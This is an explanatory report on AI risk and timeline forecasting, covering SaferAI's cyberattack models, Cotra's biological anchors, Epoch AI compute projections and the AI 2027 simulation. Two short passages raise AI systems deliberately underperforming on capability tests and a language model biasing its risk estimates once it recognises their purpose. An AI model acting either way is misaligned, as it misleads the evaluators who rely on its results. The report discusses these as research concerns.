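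Philosophers have found a similar problem in models where several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone who knows nothing about the layers should assign disaster a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to one another.

### How SaferAI models cyberattacks

The risk models from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners, published in December 2025, use more evidence than a survey of forum readers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and the report on cyberattacks described earlier applies it to nine kinds of attack. All nine models multiply the four factors mentioned there:

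yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

First, the modellers choose a scenario, which specifies who attacks whom and how. Their example attackers, targets and methods can be combined in 560 ways, and they narrow these down by looking for plausible cases, past attacks and places where AI would make a difference. They then divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do.

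Next, they estimate a baseline, the harm with little or no use of AI, from past cases and reports on cyberattacks. An expert reviews each baseline. To test this review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which shows that he read the numbers critically. But the test covered only one person and three figures, and it doesn't show that the nine unchanged probabilities were right.

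The third stage is to estimate uplift, which is how much AI changes each factor. These changes multiply. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The yearly harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success by 20%, the harm more than triples to about $65 million, although no factor rises by more than half.

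Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. In each run, the program takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves the links between that expert's answers, which Bates's program did not do. The program multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, and it also allows for alternative routes.

The model still leaves out some links between its inputs. Murray and colleagues note that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, though you would expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and each attacker tries once. With 100 attackers in both cases, an average of 2 succeed. With 50 attackers when the rate is 1% and 150 when it is 3%, the average is 2.5. The expected harm is 25% higher, even though the average number of attackers and the average success rate are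 the same.

In seven of the nine cyber models, the AI systems available during the study raised the estimated harm above the baseline. AI helped attackers through all four factors, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more. In their report on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Asking experts and language models

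Nobody can look up how much AI will raise an attacker's chance of success, so the modellers ask experts. They link the question to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. For example, they ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had an AI system that could solve a given task and any easier one, but usually failed at harder ones. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts can revise their answers after a group discussion.

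Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one of the nine models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more about harder benchmark tasks, and so about more capable AI. Forecasts of future risk depend mainly on the estimates for more capable AI, so they rely on the inputs the experts were least able to agree on.

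The process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, so the team also used a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to simulate five experts, each with a written profile. One was a "red team operator" who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences and cares about stealth.

Murray and colleagues summarise four tests of this approach:

- The language model could tell from the descriptions of benchmark tasks which ones take people longer to solve.
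- It estimated more uplift for AI systems that could solve harder tasks.
- Its estimates moved in the expected direction when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended.
- Its estimates followed a similar pattern to those of one of two groups of human experts.

In another test, they asked for estimates based on two benchmarks for AI systems with known scores on both. The estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

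These tests show that the language model is consistent and responds sensibly to changes, but they don't show that its numbers are accurate. An estimator that halved every true probability would still put the tasks and attackers in the right order. Similarity to one group of experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when another group disagrees and nobody knows which is right. The five profiles aren't five independent opinions, because the same language model produced all the answers.

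The comparison on the full cyber model gives more reason for caution. The language model's probabilities were close to the human experts', but it often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. Its estimate of total risk was lower than theirs, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues report that one rationale it generated for its lower estimates was that Cybench consists only of hacking competition tasks and so may be a poor guide to real attacks. This is a fair point, and the human experts may have overestimated the effect. But the language model was also less uncertain than they were, especially about highly capable AI, where there is the least evidence.

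Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a language model used to estimate the risks of AI is itself the kind of system being assessed. More capable systems might recognise what the questions are for, which could bias their answers. The researchers suggest combining such estimates with human oversight, but note that few people know enough about both AI and a particular type of attack to provide it.

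### Missing links, scenarios and outcomes

The paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so many of its criticisms come from people who build these models.

They write that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that modellers rarely justify this. AI abilities tend to improve together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But it is hard to include every link. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45. Each link needs its own estimate, and these estimates may be so uncertain that adding them doesn't improve the result. They therefore favour keeping models small. Another option is to run the model twice, once with each input drawn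 separately and once with a shared factor that affects all of them, and to report both results. This shows whether the links matter enough to study, without requiring 45 new estimates.

A second problem is that a model can include only some of the ways people could misuse AI, and every missing scenario could add to the total risk. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current estimates are closer to lower bounds. Such estimates may still help defenders compare scenarios, but a regulator who wants to show that a risk is below some limit needs an upper bound. The estimates may not even be lower bounds if the figures for the included scenarios are too high.

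Other simplifications push the result up or down, and it helps to list them separately:

| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimated harm |
|---|---|
| The model leaves out some scenarios | Too low |
| Each scenario leaves out some routes to success | Too low |
| Steps that all have to succeed vary together, but the program draws them separately | Too low |
| Alternative routes tend to fail together, but the program treats them as separate | Too high |
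| A few extremely damaging attacks cause much of the harm, and the estimates cover only typical damage | Too low |
| Defenders don't respond to new attacks | Too high, unless attackers adapt faster |
| Benchmark tests underestimate what the AI can do | Too low |

The problem in the last row could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues mention that testers may fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or that the system may deliberately perform badly. Either would lower the estimates in all nine models, so agreement among the models would not be evidence that the tests were accurate.

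The third gap is in the data on outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and there are few good records of near misses. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates conflict, and reports often omit whether the attackers used AI. The baseline is also becoming harder to measure, because fewer attackers work without AI. Researchers may soon be able to estimate uplift only through trials that compare how people do with and without AI, and such trials can test only parts of a risk model.

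### What an explicit estimate is good for

Several critics doubt that people should express these risks as probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts mostly offer their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence, and he recommends ways to describe uncertainty without a probability. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasts as academic work and as possibly useful to companies, but objects to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on releasing AI models openly, that would also affect people who reject the estimates.

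Modellers reply that an explicit estimate is easier to criticise and correct than a vague one. Two readers can agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime while expecting very different things. If an estimate gives a number for each step, they can find the step they disagree about. Murray and colleagues add that a model predicting ten times as much damage would be in doubt if real-world damage did not visibly increase. They also point to aviation, where US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

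The reply is a convincing reason to publish the models, but a less convincing reason to trust their totals. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and component failures. Modellers can update a model of AI catastrophe too, but many of the updates will replace one judgement with another until there are relevant outcomes or trials.

The models can still help people check whether their judgements are consistent. In Bates's survey, the experts' direct estimate of the risk was 39.1%, about a third higher than the product of their answers for the six steps. He considers the two figures roughly the same, but the gap deserves an explanation. The experts may have had in mind a route to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or they may have answered for each step without working out what their answers implied together.

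Sensitivity analysis can also show which inputs most need better evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates.

Rankings of safety measures are often more reliable than estimates of total risk. One way to check a ranking is to see whether several models put the measures in the same order, even if they disagree about the amount of damage. The five-step example shows why models might agree on the order. A measure that halves the probability of one step in every run halves the total risk, and one that cuts the probability of another step by a fifth cuts the total by a fifth, so the first measure is better whether or not the steps are linked. But it lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points if the draws are separate and by 14.8 points if one factor sets them all, so a government deciding whether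 the measure is worth its cost still needs to know how the steps are linked.

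## Checking compute projections against what was built

Compute projections are a good example of what validating a forecast involves, because they can be checked against what was built. Analysts can count chips and add up spending, and later find out how large the training runs were, although the size of the runs has turned out to be harder to measure than chips or spending. Nobody can yet check estimates of catastrophic risk this way, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with.

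### What determines training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train an AI system. For one training run, it equals:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

If 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they complete about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The number of chips depends on the developer's budget, prices, how many chips manufacturers can make and the electricity available to run them.

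Because these factors multiply, their growth rates do too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs grow 3.5x a year, and computing power per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measures for the largest language models since 2020.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a simulation of when developers would be able to train AI with roughly human abilities. She had to estimate how much compute this would take and how much developers could afford each year.

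To estimate the compute required, she used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. As Epoch AI explains, there is no one obvious way to measure the compute that "trained" the brain, so she used six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. The largest covers the calculations in all animal brains throughout evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

To estimate how much compute developers could afford, she projected spending, the price of computing power and algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute the same result takes as methods improve). Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

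| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years until 2040 | About $500 million in 2025, with costs rising 3.5x a year |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, or 1.3x a year | 1.35x a year, or 1.49x since 2023 |
| Length of the largest training runs | No growth | 1.4x a year |
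| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3x a year | About 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x |

The $500 million is what xAI's Grok 4 cost to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion and her conservative estimate was $300 million, so the real cost fell between the two. This was a good forecast for one made in 2020. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares her inputs with those from a forecasting tournament and predicts that the tournament's forecasters will be much further off on spending. Her assumption about growth after 2025 looks less accurate. It puts the largest training run at $2 billion in 2027, while growth of 3.5x a year from $500 million gives about $6 billion.

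Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander traces it to her main source, a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. In that study, the compute needed to match the 2012 system halved every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement per year. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more left to improve. Cotra had also lowered the rate to 1.3x because she thought narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards general abilities. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the choice of data accounts for the rest.

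### Which errors moved the date

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each error mattered. Alexander describes the forecast as requiring effective (efficiency-adjusted) compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In the table, physical compute combines spending, price and, where it has been measured, the length of training runs.

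| Starting in 2020 | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run inputs | 1.9x | 1.3x | 2.4x | 2051 |
| Only algorithmic efficiency corrected | 1.9x | 3.0x | 5.6x | 2036 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.8x | 2032 |

Alexander takes the corrected figures from John Crox's 2025 update, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which revises the inputs to a simulation by Tom Davidson. Davidson's simulation builds on Cotra's earlier one and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With the new inputs, it gives a date of about 2030.

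In this simplified version, algorithmic efficiency accounts for 56% of the error in the growth rate. Alexander attributes more of the error to it because he gives Cotra's original growth rate as 3.6x a year, which would raise the share to about 76%. The rate depends on the years averaged, since her projected spending rose much faster before 2025 than afterward. Algorithmic efficiency was the largest source of error on either figure, but physical compute also contributed substantially.

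All these errors made the date later, whereas the errors in the anchors mostly cancelled out. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. The date is also much less sensitive to the anchors. A tenfold error in the required compute moves the date by about two and a half years with Cotra's growth rate and by one year with the corrected rate.

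Critics wrote a lot about the strange anchors, but one of them, the blogger Nostalgebraist, also pointed out that the algorithmic forecast had little support. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that she had used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute. Her simulation gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as 2030. A wide range for algorithmic efficiency would have raised that probability and made it clearer to readers which input to question.

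None of this validates the 2030 date. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the compute required was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks her average was about right, though he allows it may have been luck. Nobody can settle this until the AI she forecast exists. Measurements so far have tested three of her trends but not the other half of her calculation, the compute required. Even the corrected trend for algorithmic efficiency is uncertain, and going from the low end of its range (2x) to the high end (6x) moves the date in the simplified version from 2034 to 2029.

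### Whether training runs can keep growing until 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP are "likely possible" by 2030. This is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Epoch AI examined four limits on training runs: electricity, chip production, training data and latency. It estimated the largest run each would allow, and the tightest limit sets the overall maximum. Latency is the delay while chips exchange results. Each step of training has to finish before the next can start, and adding chips cannot shorten a step indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, at least 15 times its estimate of the overall maximum. It expected developers to reach the electricity limit first, then the limit on chip production.

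The electricity estimate is easy to reproduce. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and the 2030 training run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 gigawatts

If training runs did not get longer, the same calculation would give 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI later estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

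As with the steps in a risk estimate, the four limits are more likely to all allow a training run of this size if a shared factor, such as how much investors are willing to spend, affects them all than if they vary independently.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asks whether growth of 4x a year is "technically feasible". Its answer is a claim about what is possible, so it would remain true even if investors lost interest in 2027 and nobody built anything close to that size. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, predicts that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030", partly on the grounds that it is feasible. This prediction also needs evidence that companies will choose to pay for the growth. The report does discuss reasons they might not, including investor sentiment and tight regulation.

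### What companies had built by late 2026

Late 2026 figures allow a partial check on the path to 2 × 10^29. The chip requirement below is a rough calculation that assumes nine months of training at 40% of the Nvidia H100 chip's full speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

| | Needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 5.6 gigawatts | About 1 gigawatt at the largest sites |
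| Chips, in H100 equivalents | About 21 million | 1.5 million at the largest site, with 3.7 million expected at another by January 2028 |
| Yearly growth | 4x in training compute | 2.5x in the computing power of chips sold |
| Capital cost | About $200 billion | About $35 billion for one site of 1.1 gigawatts |

The $200 billion comes from a separate 2025 projection by Epoch AI, in which training compute grows by 4.6x a year. The $35 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Some of the gap should close quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years.

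Chip production looks like a bigger problem. If training compute grows by 4x a year and the supply of new computing power by 2.5x, the largest training run's share of that supply would have to grow by about 1.6x a year, or more than sixfold over four years. The share has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Longer training runs would also help, but Epoch AI expects them to stop getting longer at about nine months, probably around 2027, because it will then be better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

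The figures so far are compatible with the 2024 conclusion, but the largest known training run used far less computation than the largest site could supply. At the same 40% of full speed, that site could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 operations in nine months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 1/28 as many. Either no developer has put that much capacity into a single training run, or one has and outsiders don't know.

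Training compute would have had to grow about 3x a year from Grok 4's release in mid-2025 to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If Grok 4's training run is still the largest at the end of 2026, the required rate rises to 4.5x a year.

### Counting AI systems above a legal threshold

Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the first years are precise enough that counts of AI systems could show them to be wrong. For the end of 2025, they gave a median of 45 systems above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 32 to 64. For the end of 2026, the median is 77 and the interval is 51 to 119. Above 10^26 FLOP, they expected 3 to 11 systems by the end of 2025 and 12 to 38 a year later.

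The projection's central growth rate is partly a judgement. It is a weighted average of 6.3x a year, from historical data, and 3.4x, from another analyst's forecast. The forecast has three times as much weight, which produces 4.1x. The projection also assumes that 40% of AI compute would go to training released systems in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

Epoch AI's public list has 33 systems above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. That is very close to 34, the midpoint between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. But they published in April 2025, when about 30 such systems were already known, so the comparison tests only a few months of forecasting.

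The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI marks ten of the 33 entries as speculative and names another 22 systems that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. The true count in mid-2025 could therefore have been anywhere from 23 to 55. That range is as wide as the forecast's interval for the end of the year, so it is hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

Much of the uncertainty comes from companies that publish no compute figures. For some of their systems, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on systems with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those systems, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. These estimates also assume a relationship between compute and performance, so they are poor evidence for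 a forecast that depends on the same relationship.

The total also depends on the counting rules. Epoch AI does not count different versions of one system separately. It still gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 their own entries, though it thinks both probably build on a system at least as capable as GPT-4o. A regulator might count them differently.

There is no comparable count for the end of 2025 or for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of systems were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. This fits the forecast's median increase of 32 during 2026, but it is also a prediction. Epoch AI's figures put Grok 3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP. A count of three is at the bottom of the forecast's interval for the end of 2025, but undisclosed systems could raise it.

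Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 systems above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both teams extrapolated from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weak support for either forecast. Epoch AI's range is wider, from about 10 systems if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms.

Epoch AI made one check that other forecasters could copy. It added up the electricity that all its projected training runs would need in 2030, found the total unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, and lowered the investment assumptions. A check like this can expose an implausible projection years before its outcome is known.

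### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT systems used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue this trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

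Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where OpenAI spent compute. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of data (pre-training), then improve it with further training (post-training). Until late 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for training AI to reason through problems then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old kind.

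OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a system as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were moving fast. A smaller system could still beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted OpenAI's total compute well, but a forecast of the compute used in its final training runs failed because it also assumed that those runs would keep a steady share of the total.

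Kumar and Manning's projection depends on an assumption about the share of compute that goes to final training runs. At their growth rate, a one-time halving of that share would delay each threshold crossing by about six months, and a tenfold cut would delay it by about 20 months. If the share kept falling, the growth rate itself would be lower. The present share is also disputed, with Kumar and Manning using 40% for 2024 and Epoch AI's growth model *GATE* using 90%.

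The accuracy of a compute projection also depends on which systems it tracks. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, or about 56-fold over two and a half years. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing systems used less than three times its compute. A forecaster who used the first trend to predict how much compute the best systems will need could be wrong by a factor of almost 20.

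Epoch AI expects the break to be temporary. It estimated that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. That pace can't last much more than a year, because post-training would by then make up a large share of the budget. Increasing it further would then require larger training runs again, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no reliable public figure for its training compute, so outsiders cannot check that prediction. Even GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas $200 million of pre-training at Grok 4's cost per operation would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is also unclear what a full figure should include. If a developer uses a large system to generate training data for a smaller one, some of the large system's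 compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

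## Checking simulations of AI timelines against events

Timeline simulations go further than compute projections and predict what AI will be able to do, and when. They are harder to check, because analysts can't count abilities the way they count chips, and the main event the simulations predict hasn't happened yet. The timeline simulation for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, has had an unusually thorough examination. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The main text is a story, and the numerical forecasts are in appendices, as the host of AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains. An outside critic has since gone through the code for the timelines appendix, its builders have corrected it, and enough time has passed to compare parts of the scenario with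 events.

### How the simulation gets to a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) simulate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. A superhuman coder is AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extends the trend in time horizon, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. It counts working time, so a year is 2,000 hours and a month about 167.

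| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | None |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to make it fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
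| Companies' lead over their public systems | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's estimate of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and its estimate of 3.5 months from 2024 on, which was based on few data points.

Each run also needs a growth pattern. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. If each doubling takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take:

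4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years takes 16.3 doublings, and getting to Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes 10. With the median doubling time, the waits are:

| Growth pattern | To 10 years | To 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 73 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 37 months | 29 months |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 168 months | 71 months |

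The program then shortens these waits, because it assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's version, work on algorithms starts at about 1.1 times its normal speed and reaches 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, so even the "steady" pattern accelerates in calendar time. His median date for the coder's arrival was August 2027.

Lifland puts more weight on a second simulation. It starts from the date when AI gets a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps to a superhuman coder, such as learning to work without automatic feedback. The median estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2027 and 2032, which *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* also reports.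 All three forecasts use the same structure, so the five-year spread comes from judgements about the inputs.

### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the code. It mainly criticised the pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the formula above, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so no number of doublings can take more than 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, and after that the formula gives no meaningful answer.

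A curve like this hardly depends on where it starts. One example in the dispute changes the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for any useful system.

| Inputs | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

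Making the starting system 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The last row matters more in practice. Under this growth pattern, going from Lifland's median for the required horizon to the top of his range adds only four months, even though the range is huge.

The 10% does matter. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the 37 months would become 51, and at 15% they would become 28. Yet the original program used exactly 10% in every run of this type. It also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had a margin of error. This matters less in most cases. Doubling or halving the starting horizon changes the wait for Lifland's 10 years by 4.5 months with steady doubling, and by less than a month if each doubling is 10% quicker. The change is about 20 months if each doubling is 10% slower, but he gave that pattern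 only a 10% chance.

The critique also questioned whether past data could support any such curve. METR had only eleven data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Across six curves based on different assumptions, the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

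### What the builders corrected and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agrees that many lines can fit the same data. (Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario.) They reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get quicker as AI improves, a much weaker system should have a much longer doubling time. By their rule, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double it.

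This answer is consistent, and it shows that changing one input at a time in a sensitivity analysis misleads when two inputs should change together. But it doesn't explain the last row of the table, where the starting system is the real one and the required horizon still barely affects the date.

Lifland gives two reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. The first relies on measuring a task by how long it takes a person. By that measure, an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and if AI can get there with a finite amount of computing and better algorithms, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. But the argument doesn't establish when that happens. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached a year and only then speed up, and on Jurkovic's median input the superhuman coder would have arrived before then.

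Lifland's second reason is that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another better than specialised knowledge does, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two. From his own coding experience, he guesses that this effect becomes substantial between weeks and months. He concluded that his formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones, but he found no better formula that was as simple. He now thinks 45% was too low for this growth pattern, the opposite of what titotal argued.

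They agree that the faster doubling since 2024 is weak evidence for a bend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of the system that set the 15-minute starting point, this implies a doubling time of about seven months. Measured from the forecast's publication, Lifland and Kokotajlo get about four. (They count 3.2 months between April 1 and August 7, but it is 4.2, which gives a little over five.)

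The most important correction concerned the speed-up of AI research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had algorithm research running at 3.06 times its normal speed. Lifland had meant to interpolate the amount above 1:

Program: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

Intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

titotal found the problem by running the equation backwards. It implied that AI had slowed research down in earlier years, which contradicted the builders' own estimates. Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median by nine months. In May 2025, before the critique appeared, he had already made changes inspired by another reader, Peter Johnson. These added 18 months, 13 of them from modelling diminishing returns to research better. Together, the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

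A coding mistake also made the curve in a widely shared graph rise too fast in 2025. The curve didn't come from the simulation, although some readers assumed it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the coding mistake but consider it less important than titotal does. They also mostly accepted that the RE-Bench step had no clear purpose and left it out of their next model. They still defend using judgement where data are missing, and they think a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

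### From 12 hours to a month

A simpler calculation, with no bend and no research speed-up, makes it easier to see how much depends on the trend line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The number of doublings from there to a working month is:

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

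| Doubling time | Basis | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit to systems since 2024 | January 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's fit to systems since 2023 | June 2027 |
| 207 days | Close to METR's original 7 months for 2019 to 2025 | April 2028 |

The first two fits come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Its updated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which would move the table's last date to February 2028. The choice of period alone therefore changes the date by more than a year. If the target is Lifland's 10 years instead of a month, the table's three doubling times give September 2028, December 2029 and early 2032. Reaching the target at an 80% success rate would take longer.

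METR can't yet confirm any of these dates. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. A system that reached a one-month horizon in January 2027 might get the same result.

The measurements also depend on statistical choices, which METR examined in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). A correction that month lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. In the calculation above, a 20% change in the starting value shifts the result by a third of a doubling, or between one and two months, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different period.

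A 20% error matters more to anyone trying to find out whether growth is speeding up. Here are the two main patterns in the *AI 2027* simulation, both starting at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months and no research speed-up:

| Time since the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 18 months | 4 hours | 7 hours |
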